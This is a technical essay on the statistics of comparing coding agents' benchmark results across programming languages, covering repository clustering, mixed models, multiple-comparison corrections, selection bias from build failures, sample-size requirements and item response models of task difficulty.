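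*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* advises naming specific factors that might be missing and comparing their likely strength with the strength of the measured factors. It also recommends reporting E-values for both the estimate and its confidence interval.

Language poses a further problem because it usually belongs to the whole repository. Strezhnev (2026), in *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment*, found that the usual robustness value is too pessimistic for this kind of data. A missing factor can bias the gap only through differences between repositories, but the usual calculation also lets it explain differences among tasks in the same repository. The correction divides *f*² by the share of the remaining variation in results that lies between groups. In Strezhnev's example, on rising sea levels and attitudes in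 US counties, that share was 32% and the robustness value rose from 7.4% to 12.7%. With the same share, the Go–Rust value would rise from 33% to 50%. But the Go tasks come from only five repositories, which could easily differ from the Rust ones in some important way by chance.

### The dispute over languages and bugs on GitHub

Software researchers ran into many of these problems before coding agents existed. In 2014, Ray and colleagues published a study of whether some languages produce more bugs, and Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2019), in *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality*, later tried to reproduce it. The original covered 729 GitHub projects in 17 languages and 1.5 million commits, which are saved sets of changes. It counted a commit as a bug fix if its message contained a word such as "bug", "fix" or "error". The model was a negative binomial regression, which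 suits counts that vary widely:

$$\ln \mu = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln(\text{commits}) + \beta_2 \ln(\text{age}) + \beta_3 \ln(\text{size}) + \beta_4 \ln(\text{developers}) + \beta_{\text{language}}$$

Here *μ* is the expected number of bug-fixing commits. Eleven languages differed significantly from the average. C++ had a coefficient of 0.23, which means about 26% more bug-fixing commits than average with the other variables held equal. Clojure had a coefficient of −0.29, which means 25% fewer.

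With the original data, Berger and colleagues got similar results for ten of the eleven languages. But the data had serious errors. Only 16 of the 41 "TypeScript" projects contained any TypeScript, because translation files use the same .ts extension. The original study had classed V8, a JavaScript engine written mostly in C++, as a JavaScript project, because its recorded commits were mainly JavaScript tests. In the projects that the team could check, about 20% of the commits were missing, including 80% of the Perl commits.

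The bug labels were also unreliable. Ten professional developers reviewed 400 commits, with three judging each one. They judged that 36% of the commits labeled as bug fixes were not bug fixes, and that 11% of the other commits were. Some errors arose because the keyword search matched "fix" inside "infix". Berger and colleagues then refitted the model to 100,000 resampled datasets with random labeling errors at these rates, using a stricter significance threshold because they were testing 16 languages at once. Only C++, Clojure, Haskell and Ruby still differed significantly from the average. C++'s coefficient fell to 0.16 and Clojure's shrank to −0.15, and the model's predicted ranges of bug fixes for individual projects in these two languages overlapped substantially.

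Ray, Devanbu and Filkov (2019), in *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019*, replied that they had reported only a weak association and had warned that other factors might explain it. That is fair, but it doesn't resolve the problems in the data. Berger and colleagues also found that 26 of the papers citing the original study described its associations as effects.

Even the correction for labeling errors assumed that they were equally common in every language, but one PHP project had 80% false positives and another project had 10%. Tests in a coding benchmark could similarly reject good patches more often in one language than in another, and adjusting for patch size would not fix that.

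*Applying Bayesian Analysis Guidelines to Empirical Software Engineering Data* (2021) reanalyzed the same data and found that removing the size covariate, the number of inserted lines, made almost no difference to the model's predictions. Including it may therefore have done little to make projects comparable. The predictions improved greatly when each project had its own baseline and the covariates' effects could vary by language.

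### Regressions of agent results in 2025 and 2026

Recent regressions of agent results have mostly left out programming language. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) modeled whether developers merged 31,268 pull requests from agents. Each extra commit lowered the odds of merging by about 5%, while the numbers of files and directories made no significant difference. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) controlled for lines changed, files, kind of task and agent. Either model could include a language term, but its coefficient would reflect both what developers accept and what agents can do. Only 35.7% of the rejected pull requests examined in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) were clear failures by the agent.

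A project's past merge rate for agent pull requests would be an important control in such a model. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' fixes for performance problems. Projects that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of the fixes, and projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. If Go projects accept agents' work more readily than Java projects do, the difference would look like an effect of language in a model without this control.

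*Kozuchi Agent* comes closer to the model in this section because its outcome is passing a benchmark's tests. In its regression for SWE-bench Verified, the length of the agent's patch is no longer significant after accounting for how often other systems solved each task. Other systems' results are a powerful measure of difficulty within Python, but in a comparison between languages they would hide any weakness that all the systems share, as would difficulty levels based on failed tasks.

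Studies that compare languages tend to have few controls. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) tracked one company's code as it switched from Claude Opus to a local model. The share of commits that were fixes rose from 48.4% to 86.8% in Python and from 41.7% to 63.3% in TypeScript. The paper credits TypeScript's compiler with catching errors early, but didn't adjust for the difficulty of the work in each language. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of the coding tool Cursor, also found differences between language groups but cautions against attributing them to the languages.

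*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) controls for projects more strictly, by comparing merged pull requests only within the same repository. Its model gives each repository its own intercept, which absorbs everything constant within that repository, including the project's culture and typical difficulty. But if every task in a repository is in the same language, the intercept also absorbs the language effect, and the model can't estimate a language gap.

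## Few repositories per language: how uncertain the adjusted gap is

The tasks in a repository usually share one main language, so comparing Go with Rust means comparing a few Go projects with a few Rust projects. Adding forty tasks from Caddy, a web server written in Go, would improve the estimate of an agent's performance on Caddy much more than the estimate of its performance on Go in general, because Caddy's design and tests affect all of its tasks.

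### What another task from the same project is worth

Statisticians call this clustering: results from the same group resemble each other more than results from different groups. The intraclass correlation measures it as the share of the variance that lies between groups:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the repositories' underlying resolve rates, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of results within a repository. If the intraclass correlation is zero, results on tasks from the same repository are no more alike than results on tasks from different repositories. If it is one, an agent solves all of a repository's tasks or none, so 14 Caddy tasks carry as much information as a single task.

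For *n* tasks with *m* from each repository, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

The denominator is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of the average. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated the correlation for 129 systems on the Python tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The median was 0.034, and half the systems fell between 0.024 and 0.049. At a resolve rate of 50%, even the median correlation means that repositories' underlying rates have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

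As *m* grows, the information from one repository approaches that of 1/*ρ* independent tasks, or 29 at Qiu's median *ρ*. By this formula, the 397 tasks from GitHub's command-line tool in *Multi-SWE-bench* carry about as much information as 27 independent tasks. With five repositories per language and unlimited tasks from each, the 95% margin of error on a language gap would still be about plus or minus 11 points. Clustering loses less information in a small benchmark. For example, the 42 Go tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual are equivalent to about 33 independent ones.

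Qiu checked the effect of having few repositories by repeatedly drawing 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The standard deviation of a system's score was 7.1 points when the tasks came from anywhere in the benchmark and 9.0 points when 20 came from each of two repositories. The 40 tasks from two repositories therefore gave about as precise a score as 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole benchmark.

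The correlation can be much higher than 0.034. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found values from 0.08 to 0.16 for three measures of coding-agent sessions. The Fujitsu system solved no Logstash tasks, and whether a task comes from Logstash explains 20% of the variance in the system's Java results.

Adjusting for difficulty can lower the correlation between results from the same repository. When Qiu grouped tasks by how many other systems had solved them, the median correlation fell to 0.012, so differences in difficulty accounted for much of the variation between those repositories. A good difficulty measure would therefore make the estimated gap more precise as well as less biased. Patch length is a weaker measure and would probably help less.

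### A random intercept for each repository

A mixed model builds clustering into the regression by giving each repository its own offset:

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha_i + \beta_{L(r)} + \boldsymbol{\gamma}\cdot\mathbf{x}_j + u_r, \qquad u_r \sim N(0, \tau^2)$$

The first three terms are the agent, language and difficulty terms of an ordinary logistic regression. The random intercept, $u_r$, makes every task in repository *r* easier or harder by the same amount in log-odds. To keep these intercepts from absorbing the language effect, the mixed model assumes that they come from a normal distribution with mean zero in every language. If a benchmark happens to include unusually hard Go projects, the model therefore counts their extra difficulty as part of the effect of Go.

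On the log-odds scale, the intraclass correlation is $\tau^2/(\tau^2 + \pi^2/3)$, where $\pi^2/3$, or 3.29, is the variance of the standard logistic distribution. A $\tau$ of 0.37 gives a correlation of 0.04. With that $\tau$, an agent with a 50% chance of success in an average repository has a 59% chance in one that is one standard deviation easier.

Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, fitted models of this kind to agents' pull requests. The correlation for whether a project rejected a pull request was 0.26 after adjusting for the change, the agent and several features of the repository, including its main language. Across seven outcomes, these adjustments removed between 27% and 45% of the variance between repositories, so most of it came from something other than language or the other measured features.

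The model also gives large repositories less weight per task. In the linear version, a repository with *n* tasks has a weight proportional to $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, so all repositories approach equal weight as *ρ* approaches one. This matters for a benchmark where one project supplies a third of a language's tasks.

Difficulty effects are easier to estimate than language effects, because tasks in the same repository differ in difficulty but not in language. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, whose benchmark has 61 repositories, many with several tasks, found a correlation of −0.42 between patch length and success within repositories (95% interval −0.52 to −0.32). A language coefficient depends on differences between repositories, and with five or seven per language the model can barely estimate *τ*. Such models can also fail to converge. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They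 Author* had this problem and used ordinary regressions with clustered standard errors instead.

### Rust and Go, project by project

Clustered standard errors widen the estimate's margin of error without changing the estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends them for any evaluation with related questions, and found that they were up to three times as large as ordinary standard errors on reading tests with many questions per passage.

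Khandpur's spring 2025 results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are detailed enough to calculate them. The table compares the number of tasks the agent solved in each Go and Rust project with the number expected at its average solve rate for that language.

| Project | Language | Solved | Expected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caddy | Go | 2 of 14 | 4.3 | −2.3 |
| Prometheus | Go | 3 of 8 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
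| Gin | Go | 3 of 8 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| Hugo | Go | 2 of 7 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| Terraform | Go | 3 of 5 | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| Tokio | Rust | 5 of 9 | 5.2 | −0.2 |
| bat | Rust | 6 of 8 | 4.7 | +1.3 |
| axum | Rust | 4 of 7 | 4.1 | −0.1 |
| Ruff | Rust | 2 of 7 | 4.1 | −2.1 |
| coreutils | Rust | 2 of 5 | 2.9 | −0.9 |
| Nushell | Rust | 5 of 5 | 2.9 | +2.1 |
| ripgrep | Rust | 1 of 2 | 1.2 | −0.2 |

The agent solved 13 of 42 Go tasks (31.0%) and 25 of 43 Rust tasks (58.1%), a gap of 27.2 points. If all 85 tasks were independent, the standard error would be

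$$\sqrt{\frac{0.310 \times 0.690}{42} + \frac{0.581 \times 0.419}{43}} = 10.4 \text{ points}$$

and the 95% interval would be 27 ± 20, or from 7 to 47 points.

The clustered version uses the differences in the table. For a language with *n* tasks in *k* repositories, it is

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\frac{k}{k-1}\sum_r d_r^2}$$

where $d_r$ is the difference for repository *r*. This gives 7.6 points for Go and 8.5 for Rust, and 11.4 for the gap. With only 12 repositories, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.23 instead of 1.96, so the interval is 27 ± 25, or from 2 to 53 points.

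Without the factor *k*/(*k* − 1) and the larger multiplier, the clustered margin would also be ± 20. The extra width allows for having so few repositories, so it isn't evidence that these 12 differ more than chance would predict. All 41 repositories in Khandpur's results give an intraclass correlation within languages of about 0.036, close to Qiu's median for Python, but the data are compatible with anything from zero to roughly 0.15. The margin on the Rust–Go gap is ± 23 at a correlation of 0.036 and ± 29 at 0.15.

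Clustered methods are unreliable with so few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a minimum of about 50 clusters and warns that with 11 to 20, tests designed for a 5% false-alarm rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. Qiu tested another common method, which resamples whole repositories. When 40 tasks came from four repositories, its 95% intervals contained the true score only 82% of the time, and with two repositories, 53% of the time. Ordinary intervals widened using a correlation estimated from other systems' results contained the true score 94% or 95% of the time. For a benchmark with five Go projects, an outside estimate of the correlation is probably better than one from the Go results alone.

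The gap depends heavily on which projects are included. Without Caddy, the agent's rate on Go rises to 39% and the gap shrinks to 19 points. Removing Nushell as well reduces it to 13. Removing Terraform and Ruff instead widens it to 37. If every project counts equally, the gap is 22 points, plus or minus 26, so the interval includes zero.

### The widest of 21 gaps

Rust and Go attract attention because they are near opposite ends of the ranking. The benchmark's seven language groups form 21 pairs, and the widest gap is 29.6 points, between Rust and C/C++. Even if an agent were equally good at every language, the widest of 21 gaps would often look large.

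The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of comparisons. With 21 pairs, the threshold for each falls from 5% to 0.24%. The margin on the Rust–Go gap grows to ± 31 with ordinary errors and ± 46 with clustered ones, and both intervals include zero. With ordinary errors, the correction raises the *p*-value for the Rust–C/C++ gap from 0.004 to 0.08.

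The Bonferroni correction is somewhat too strict here because the pairs share languages. A single test of whether all seven languages have the same resolve rate avoids this problem. It gives a *p*-value of 0.03 if the tasks are independent, but about 0.10 when it compares the variation between languages with the variation between repositories of the same language. Even before any adjustment for difficulty, the 2025 results suggest but don't establish that resolve rates differ between languages.

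### Sixty tasks per language from one pipeline

*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) collected 32,079 tasks from 3,617 repositories in 20 languages with a single automated pipeline. The team then drew 60 tasks at random in each of five languages and ran seven models three times on every task, all in the mini-SWE-agent scaffold. The models are about a year old, but the design is much better suited to comparing languages. The dataset averages nine tasks per repository, so a random sample of 60 probably covers dozens of projects.

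| Model | Python (%) | JavaScript (%) | Rust (%) | Go (%) | Scala (%) | Python minus Go (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.1 | 26.7 | 28.9 | 15.0 | 19.4 | 21 ± 14 |
| GLM 4.7 | 27.2 | 26.1 | 24.4 | 17.2 | 11.7 | 10 ± 14 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 26.1 | 26.1 | 20.6 | 15.6 | 7.8 | 11 ± 13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.6 | 25.0 | 21.1 | 11.7 | 7.2 | 14 ± 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 23.3 | 24.4 | 21.7 | 12.2 | 5.6 | 11 ± 12 |
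| GPT 5.2 | 20.6 | 24.4 | 21.7 | 11.1 | 7.2 | 9 ± 12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.9 | 13.3 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 2.8 | −1 ± 9 |

The 95% intervals for Opus 4.5 are 24% to 48% on Python, 18% to 39% on Rust, 16% to 37% on JavaScript, 11% to 28% on Scala and 7% to 23% on Go. The last column of the table combines the published standard errors for Python and Go. Only Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash have a gap between these two languages that clearly differs from zero. The Opus gap remains significant after correcting for the ten pairs of languages (*p* = 0.04), but not after also correcting for its selection from seven models.

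The models again score poorly on Go, in what should be a largely different set of projects, so Caddy alone is less likely to explain the low Go scores in SWE-bench Multilingual. But Rust's lead over Go is smaller here, at 14 ± 13 points for Opus 4.5 and 8 points on average across the seven models, compared with 27 to 31 points in SWE-bench Multilingual. Such a drop is common when an early gap stood out among many and is then measured in new data.

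All the languages share one pipeline, which removes several differences that complicate other comparisons. Each task has to come from a merged pull request that resolves an issue and changes the tests. An agent builds the environment, three validation runs have to give the same result, and three language models have to rate the issue as clear enough to solve.

Some differences between languages remain. For large languages such as Python, Go and Rust, the pipeline accepts only repositories with at least 25 stars and 15 closed issues. For smaller ones, including Scala, the minimums are 10 stars and one closed issue. Scala's low scores may therefore partly reflect less established projects. The team tested the clarity judges only against human ratings of Python issues. Rust programmers often put tests in the same file as the code, which makes it harder to separate the gold patch from its tests.

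The pipeline also doesn't make tasks equally hard or equally fair. Badertdinov and colleagues labeled tasks for defects, such as tests that require a function name the issue never mentions. Within three attempts, Gemini 3 Flash solved 34% of clean tasks and 4% of defective tasks with similar languages and patch sizes. A language with more defective tasks would therefore score lower.

### Projects that never reach the benchmark

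A benchmark can include only projects its makers manage to build and test. Khandpur lost about 30% of candidate repositories this way, and automated pipelines lose far more. Badertdinov and colleagues tried to set up 21,692 repositories, and only 4,006 (18%) produced a working task.

The loss differs by language. *Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked ten models to build a working environment and write a test that failed before a fix and passed after it. The models' average success rate was 54.5% in Go, 37% in Python, 16% in Rust and 11% in both Java and C++. Go has a standard system for declaring dependencies, while Java, Rust and C++ builds more often need particular compilers and system libraries. These figures come from only four or five repositories per language, so the exact ranking is uncertain. *DockSmith* (2026), a specialized build agent, raised the overall rate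 slightly but still did worst in C/C++, Java and Rust.

*SWE-rebench V2* shows signs of the same imbalance. After the filter on stars and issues, it had about 1.5 times as many candidate tasks in Python as in Go. Python makes up 21.6% of the finished dataset and Go 20.6%, so a Go task was about 1.4 times as likely as a Python one to get through the remaining steps.

Suppose that in both Go and Java, half the tasks come from projects that are simple to build, where an agent resolves 70%, and half from complicated ones, where it resolves 40%. The agent's true rate is 55% in each language. If a pipeline keeps 90% of the simple Go tasks and 60% of the complicated ones, the measured Go rate is 58%. If it keeps 50% of the simple Java tasks and 5% of the complicated ones, the measured Java rate is 67%, and the pipeline has created a 9-point gap between the languages.

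This could help explain why Go, the easiest language to build in the experiment by Fu and colleagues, scores below Rust and Java in SWE-bench Multilingual. C and C++ don't fit the pattern, because they are hard to build and also score badly. Testing the explanation would require counting the rejected projects in each language and measuring how they differed from the accepted ones. Adding more repositories from the same pipeline would shrink the margin of error without removing the bias.

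### How many repositories would be enough

Combining the usual sample-size formula with the design effect gives the number of repositories needed per language:

$$k = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \; 2p(1-p)\,[1 + (m-1)\rho]}{m\,\delta^2}$$

Here *δ* is the gap to detect, *p* is the average resolve rate and *m* is the number of tasks per repository. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, the *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84. With resolve rates near 50%, an intraclass correlation of 0.035 and eight tasks per repository, a 10-point gap requires

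$$\frac{7.85 \times 0.5 \times 1.245}{8 \times 0.01} \approx 61 \text{ repositories}$$

in each language. A 5-point gap requires four times as many.

| Tasks per repository | Repositories for a 10-point gap | Repositories for a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 392 | 1,570 |
| 8 | 61 | 244 |
| 50 | 21 | 85 |
| Unlimited | 14 | 55 |

SWE-bench Multilingual has four to seven repositories per language, too few to detect a 10-point gap even with unlimited tasks. *SWE-rebench V2* probably has enough repositories in its largest languages to detect a 5-point gap, but detecting a gap that small would take about 2,000 tasks per language instead of 60.

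The number of repositories required depends on the assumptions. It falls from 61 to 53 if a difficulty adjustment lowers the correlation to 0.012, and rises to about 100 if the correlation is 0.15. Resolve rates near 90% cut it by almost two thirds, because results vary less when agents resolve most tasks. Testing all 21 pairs of languages nearly doubles it. Reweighting tasks to a common difficulty mix raises it further by lowering the effective sample size.

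Running each task several times reduces the uncertainty only a little, because the differences between repositories remain. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, 22.8% of task-agent combinations had mixed results over three runs. This implies that luck in a single run accounts for a little under 40% of the variance, and that averaging three runs removes about a quarter of the total.

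Two agents, unlike two languages, can be compared on the same tasks. Differences between projects then largely cancel, so the comparison needs far fewer repositories. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compared two setups of one model using only 11 repositories from SWE-bench Verified and found a difference of 17.2 points, with an interval from 9.6 to 20.1.

A surviving share is even harder to estimate, because it divides one uncertain gap by another. The benchmark of recorded coding sessions has an example that doesn't involve language. Agents resolved 25.8% of the tasks where the developer had originally objected to an agent's work and 36.6% of the tasks with no objection, a raw gap of 10.8 points. Adjusting for conversation length reduced the gap to 2.3 points, a surviving share of 21%. But resampling repositories gave an interval for the adjusted gap that ran from 13.6 points in the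 original direction to 13.5 points in the opposite direction. Even if the raw gap were known exactly, the surviving share could be anywhere from 126% to −124%.

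## Item response models: estimating difficulty from pass and fail records

Item response models estimate a task's difficulty from agents' results on it, whereas patch length, fix time and the other covariates describe the task without using those results. A task counts as hard if agents that solve most other tasks fail it. Psychologists developed these models for exams, where the models can put candidates on one scale even when the candidates answered different questions. They offer a way to compare Python tasks with Rust tasks for coding agents without deciding how much work a line of Rust represents.

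### The Rasch model

The Rasch model, the simplest of the family, gives each agent *i* an ability *θ* and each task *j* a difficulty *β*. The chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

$$P(y_{ij}=1)=\sigma(\theta_i-\beta_j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

*y* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and *σ* is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. An agent has a 50% chance of passing a task whose difficulty equals the agent's ability. The table gives the chances of passing for three invented agents.

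| Agent | Task 1 (difficulty −1) | Task 2 (difficulty 0) | Task 3 (difficulty 1) | Task 4 (difficulty 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (ability 2) | 95% | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| Middling (ability 0) | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| Weak (ability −1) | 50% | 27% | 12% | 5% |

The strong agent's log-odds of passing are two higher than the middling agent's on every task, but its lead in pass probability ranges from 22 percentage points on task 1 to 46 on task 3.

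Analysts can estimate a difference in difficulty without knowing any agent's ability. Consider only the agents that solved exactly one of tasks 2 and 3. For an agent of any ability,

$$\frac{P(\text{solves 2, fails 3})}{P(\text{solves 3, fails 2})}=\frac{e^{\theta-\beta_2}}{e^{\theta-\beta_3}}=e^{\beta_3-\beta_2}$$

and *θ* cancels. If 30 of these agents solved task 2 and 10 solved task 3, task 3 is about ln(30/10) = 1.1 units harder, whether the agents were strong or weak. A plain failure rate lacks this property, because a task looks easy if only strong agents attempted it.

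### Tasks that separate agents well or badly

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination *a* for each task, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability:

$$P(y_{ij}=1)=\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i-\beta_j)\big)$$

Suppose a task has difficulty 0, and two agents have abilities of −1 and 1. If the task's discrimination is 2, their chances of passing are 12% and 88%. If it is 0.5, their chances are 38% and 62%, so a pass is much weaker evidence of ability. A coding task might have low discrimination if its tests depend partly on luck or on a detail that the issue never mentions.

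When tasks differ in discrimination, which of two tasks is harder can depend on the agent's ability. An agent of ability 0 has a 50% chance of passing the task with difficulty 0 and discrimination 0.5, but a 27% chance of passing one with difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 2. For an agent of ability 2, the chances are 73% and 95%, so the second task is easier. A difference in average difficulty between two languages is therefore easier to interpret in the Rasch model, where all tasks have the same discrimination.

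Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, go further and give each task a floor *c* and a ceiling *d*:

$$P(y_{ij}=1)=c_j+(d_j-c_j)\,\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i-\beta_j)\big)$$

A four-parameter model includes a minimum and a maximum chance of success for each task, and both suit coding tasks. A leaked fix could give even weak agents some chance of success, and tests that reject valid patches could keep strong agents well below 100%. But estimating four parameters per task takes far more results than estimating one, and most multilingual benchmarks have results from few agents.

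### Fitting the model

Software looks for the abilities and difficulties that make the recorded results most probable, which means maximizing

$$\sum_{i,j}\Big[y_{ij}\ln p_{ij}+(1-y_{ij})\ln(1-p_{ij})\Big]$$

over the attempts that took place. Missing attempts simply don't enter the sum. In the Rasch model, the best fit makes each task's expected number of passes equal its actual number. If 12 of 30 agents solved a task, its difficulty moves up or down until the 30 predicted chances add up to 12.

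The zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. Analysts usually fix the scale by setting the average ability or difficulty to zero. In the two-parameter model the size of a unit is also arbitrary, since doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every discrimination gives the same predictions. A difficulty of 1.3 from one fitted model therefore can't be compared with a 1.3 from another.

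If every agent fails a task, the agents' predicted chances of passing it must add up to zero, which requires an infinite difficulty. The data show only that the task is too hard for these agents. Similarly, a task that every agent solves has an estimated difficulty of negative infinity, and an agent that passes or fails every task it attempts has no finite ability estimate. This was true of 22 of the 192 agents in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Terminal-Bench* records, which cover 89 command-line tasks.

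A common way to keep the estimates finite is to add a prior, an assumption about how abilities and difficulties are distributed, which pulls extreme estimates toward the middle. For a task no agent solved, the estimated difficulty then depends heavily on that assumption.

Tasks near the extremes are also hard to place. If the agents' abilities are known, the standard error of a task's difficulty is roughly

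$$SE(\beta_j)\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})}}$$

If 30 agents each have a 50% chance of solving a task, the standard error of its estimated difficulty is 0.37 logits. If each has a 95% chance, the standard error is 0.84. The newest agents solve nearly all the tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual, so they are of little use for estimating how difficult each task is, and older and weaker agents provide most of the information.

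*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) excluded tasks that no agent solved from a set of cybersecurity challenges because their difficulty estimates would be unreliable. Doing this can bias a language comparison. If 40% of the Rust tasks and 5% of the Python tasks go unsolved by every agent, excluding them removes the hardest part of the Rust set but little of the Python set, which makes Rust look easier than it is.

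A large part of *Multi-SWE-bench* may be too hard to help rank the agents listed on its Stanford page. The page shows twelve sample tasks chosen to span the range of difficulty, and seven of them had not been solved by any listed system. The unsolved tasks include some in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Rust.

### Linking tasks in different languages

Suppose ten agents attempted only Python tasks and ten others attempted only Rust tasks. Adding one to the ability of every Rust agent and the difficulty of every Rust task changes none of the model's predictions, so the results can't show whether the Rust tasks are harder. Software that uses a prior will still produce an answer, but it will come from an assumption about the agents, such as that both groups are equally able on average.

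Difficulty estimates for two sets of tasks are on the same scale only if some agents attempted both sets or some tasks appear in both. Real repositories rarely contain the same task in two languages, so the comparison has to rely on agents that attempted both sets. Suppose one agent resolves 70% of the Python tasks and 50% of the Rust tasks, and all tasks within a language are equally hard. Its log-odds of success are 0.85 in Python and 0 in Rust, so the Rust tasks are 0.85 units harder. A second agent attempted only the Rust tasks and resolved 60% of them. Its log-odds in Python should be 0.41 + 0.85 = 1.26, which is a 78% chance of resolving each task.

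If the common agent is weaker at Rust, though, the model counts that weakness as extra difficulty in the Rust tasks.

When several agents have attempted both sets of tasks, analysts can check whether the difference in difficulty is the same for each agent. At launch, SWE-bench published Multilingual results for only one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because of the cost. If all tasks within a set are equally hard, those results imply that the Multilingual tasks are 0.81 units harder than the Python tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The 2026 runs by Zheng and colleagues put the difference at 0.35 for Claude Opus 4.7 and zero for GPT 5.5. Those runs included only 50 Python tasks, so the 95% margins are about ±0.8 and ±0.7, and the disagreement could be due to chance. If a larger sample confirmed it, no single difference in difficulty would hold for every agent.

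### When the scaffold changes with the language

The link between languages can fail if agents run in one scaffold for Python and another for everything else. The Stanford records for *Multi-SWE-bench* use OpenHands for Python and MopenHands for the other languages. The sample tasks show the same split for Agentless and SWE-agent, which also have adapted versions for other languages. No system shown in the sample tasks has results for both Python and another language. If the full records follow the same pattern, no shared system connects the Python tasks to the rest.

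The site's ranking of systems by average score has the same weakness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands ranks first at 57.1%, ahead of CodeArts-Agent with GLM-5.1 at 54.3%. But the displayed results for OpenHands are all on Python tasks, while those for CodeArts-Agent include a C task. If the two systems attempted different tasks, their averages don't show which is better.

An analyst could link the Python and TypeScript tasks by treating OpenHands and MopenHands as the same scaffold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pass rates of 52.2% on Python and 2.2% on TypeScript would then place the TypeScript tasks 3.9 units above the Python ones in difficulty. Treating SWE-agent and MSWE-agent as the same scaffold, with rates of 45.8% and 11.2%, gives a gap of only 1.9 units, and the two-unit difference between the estimates comes from the scaffolds.

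Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, propose a more flexible link. They split an agent's ability into one part for the language model *m* and another for the scaffold *s*:

$$P(y_{msj}=1)=\sigma(\theta_m+\theta_s-\beta_j)$$

Two benchmarks can then share a scale even if no complete agent attempted both, as long as enough models and scaffolds recur across the benchmarks. Ge and colleagues used this method to combine SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO, in which agents have to make programs run faster. The average difficulty was −0.87 for Verified, 0.41 for Pro and 2.91 for GSO. An agent with a 70% chance of solving an average Verified task would have a 39% chance of solving an average Pro task. This comparison leaves out tasks that no agent solved, so it may understate how much harder Pro is.

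The split predicts results well. For combinations of model and scaffold absent from the fitting data, the AUC on SWE-bench Verified was 0.930. A model fitted to all the results reached 0.949, and each task's average solve rate alone gave 0.852. The ability estimates for individual scaffolds are less reliable, because 46 of the 72 scaffolds appear only once.

Splitting ability this way still wouldn't put Python and the other languages in *Multi-SWE-bench* on the same difficulty scale. If MopenHands and the other adapted scaffolds ran only on non-Python tasks, adding one to their abilities and one to the difficulty of those tasks would leave every prediction unchanged. At least one scaffold has to run on both Python and non-Python tasks.

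The split also assumes that a scaffold helps or hurts equally on every task. On Python, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's log-odds of passing were 0.26 higher with OpenHands than with SWE-agent. On TypeScript, they were 1.7 lower with the adapted version of OpenHands than with the adapted version of SWE-agent. If each scaffold and its adapted version had the same ability, the difference would be the same in both languages. Ge and colleagues warn that the assumption may fail as companies train models alongside specialized scaffolds.

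### Predicting the difficulty of new tasks

An ordinary item response model can't place a task until agents have attempted it. Ge and colleagues try to predict its difficulty from its contents. They first fit the Rasch model to existing results, then hold the estimated difficulties fixed and fit a ridge regression to them:

$$\min_{w,b}\;\sum_j\big(\beta_j-w\cdot f_j-b\big)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

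Here *f* is the list of a task's features, *w* is the list of their weights, and *b* is a constant. The last term penalizes large weights, which keeps a regression with many features from fitting noise.

Language models produce the features. One model converts the issue and the gold patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Claude Opus 4.6 rates the issue, tests and gold patch on 12 scales, such as how much debugging the task needs, and GPT-5.4 explores the repository and adds three more ratings.

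The table shows how well the predictions work. The baseline uses only an average success rate from other tasks. The oracle is an item response model fitted to all the results, including those it predicts, so its score is the best this kind of model could reach.

| What was new | Baseline AUC | AUC with task features | Oracle AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
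| Tasks in SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| The whole of SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.667 to 0.696 | 0.913 |
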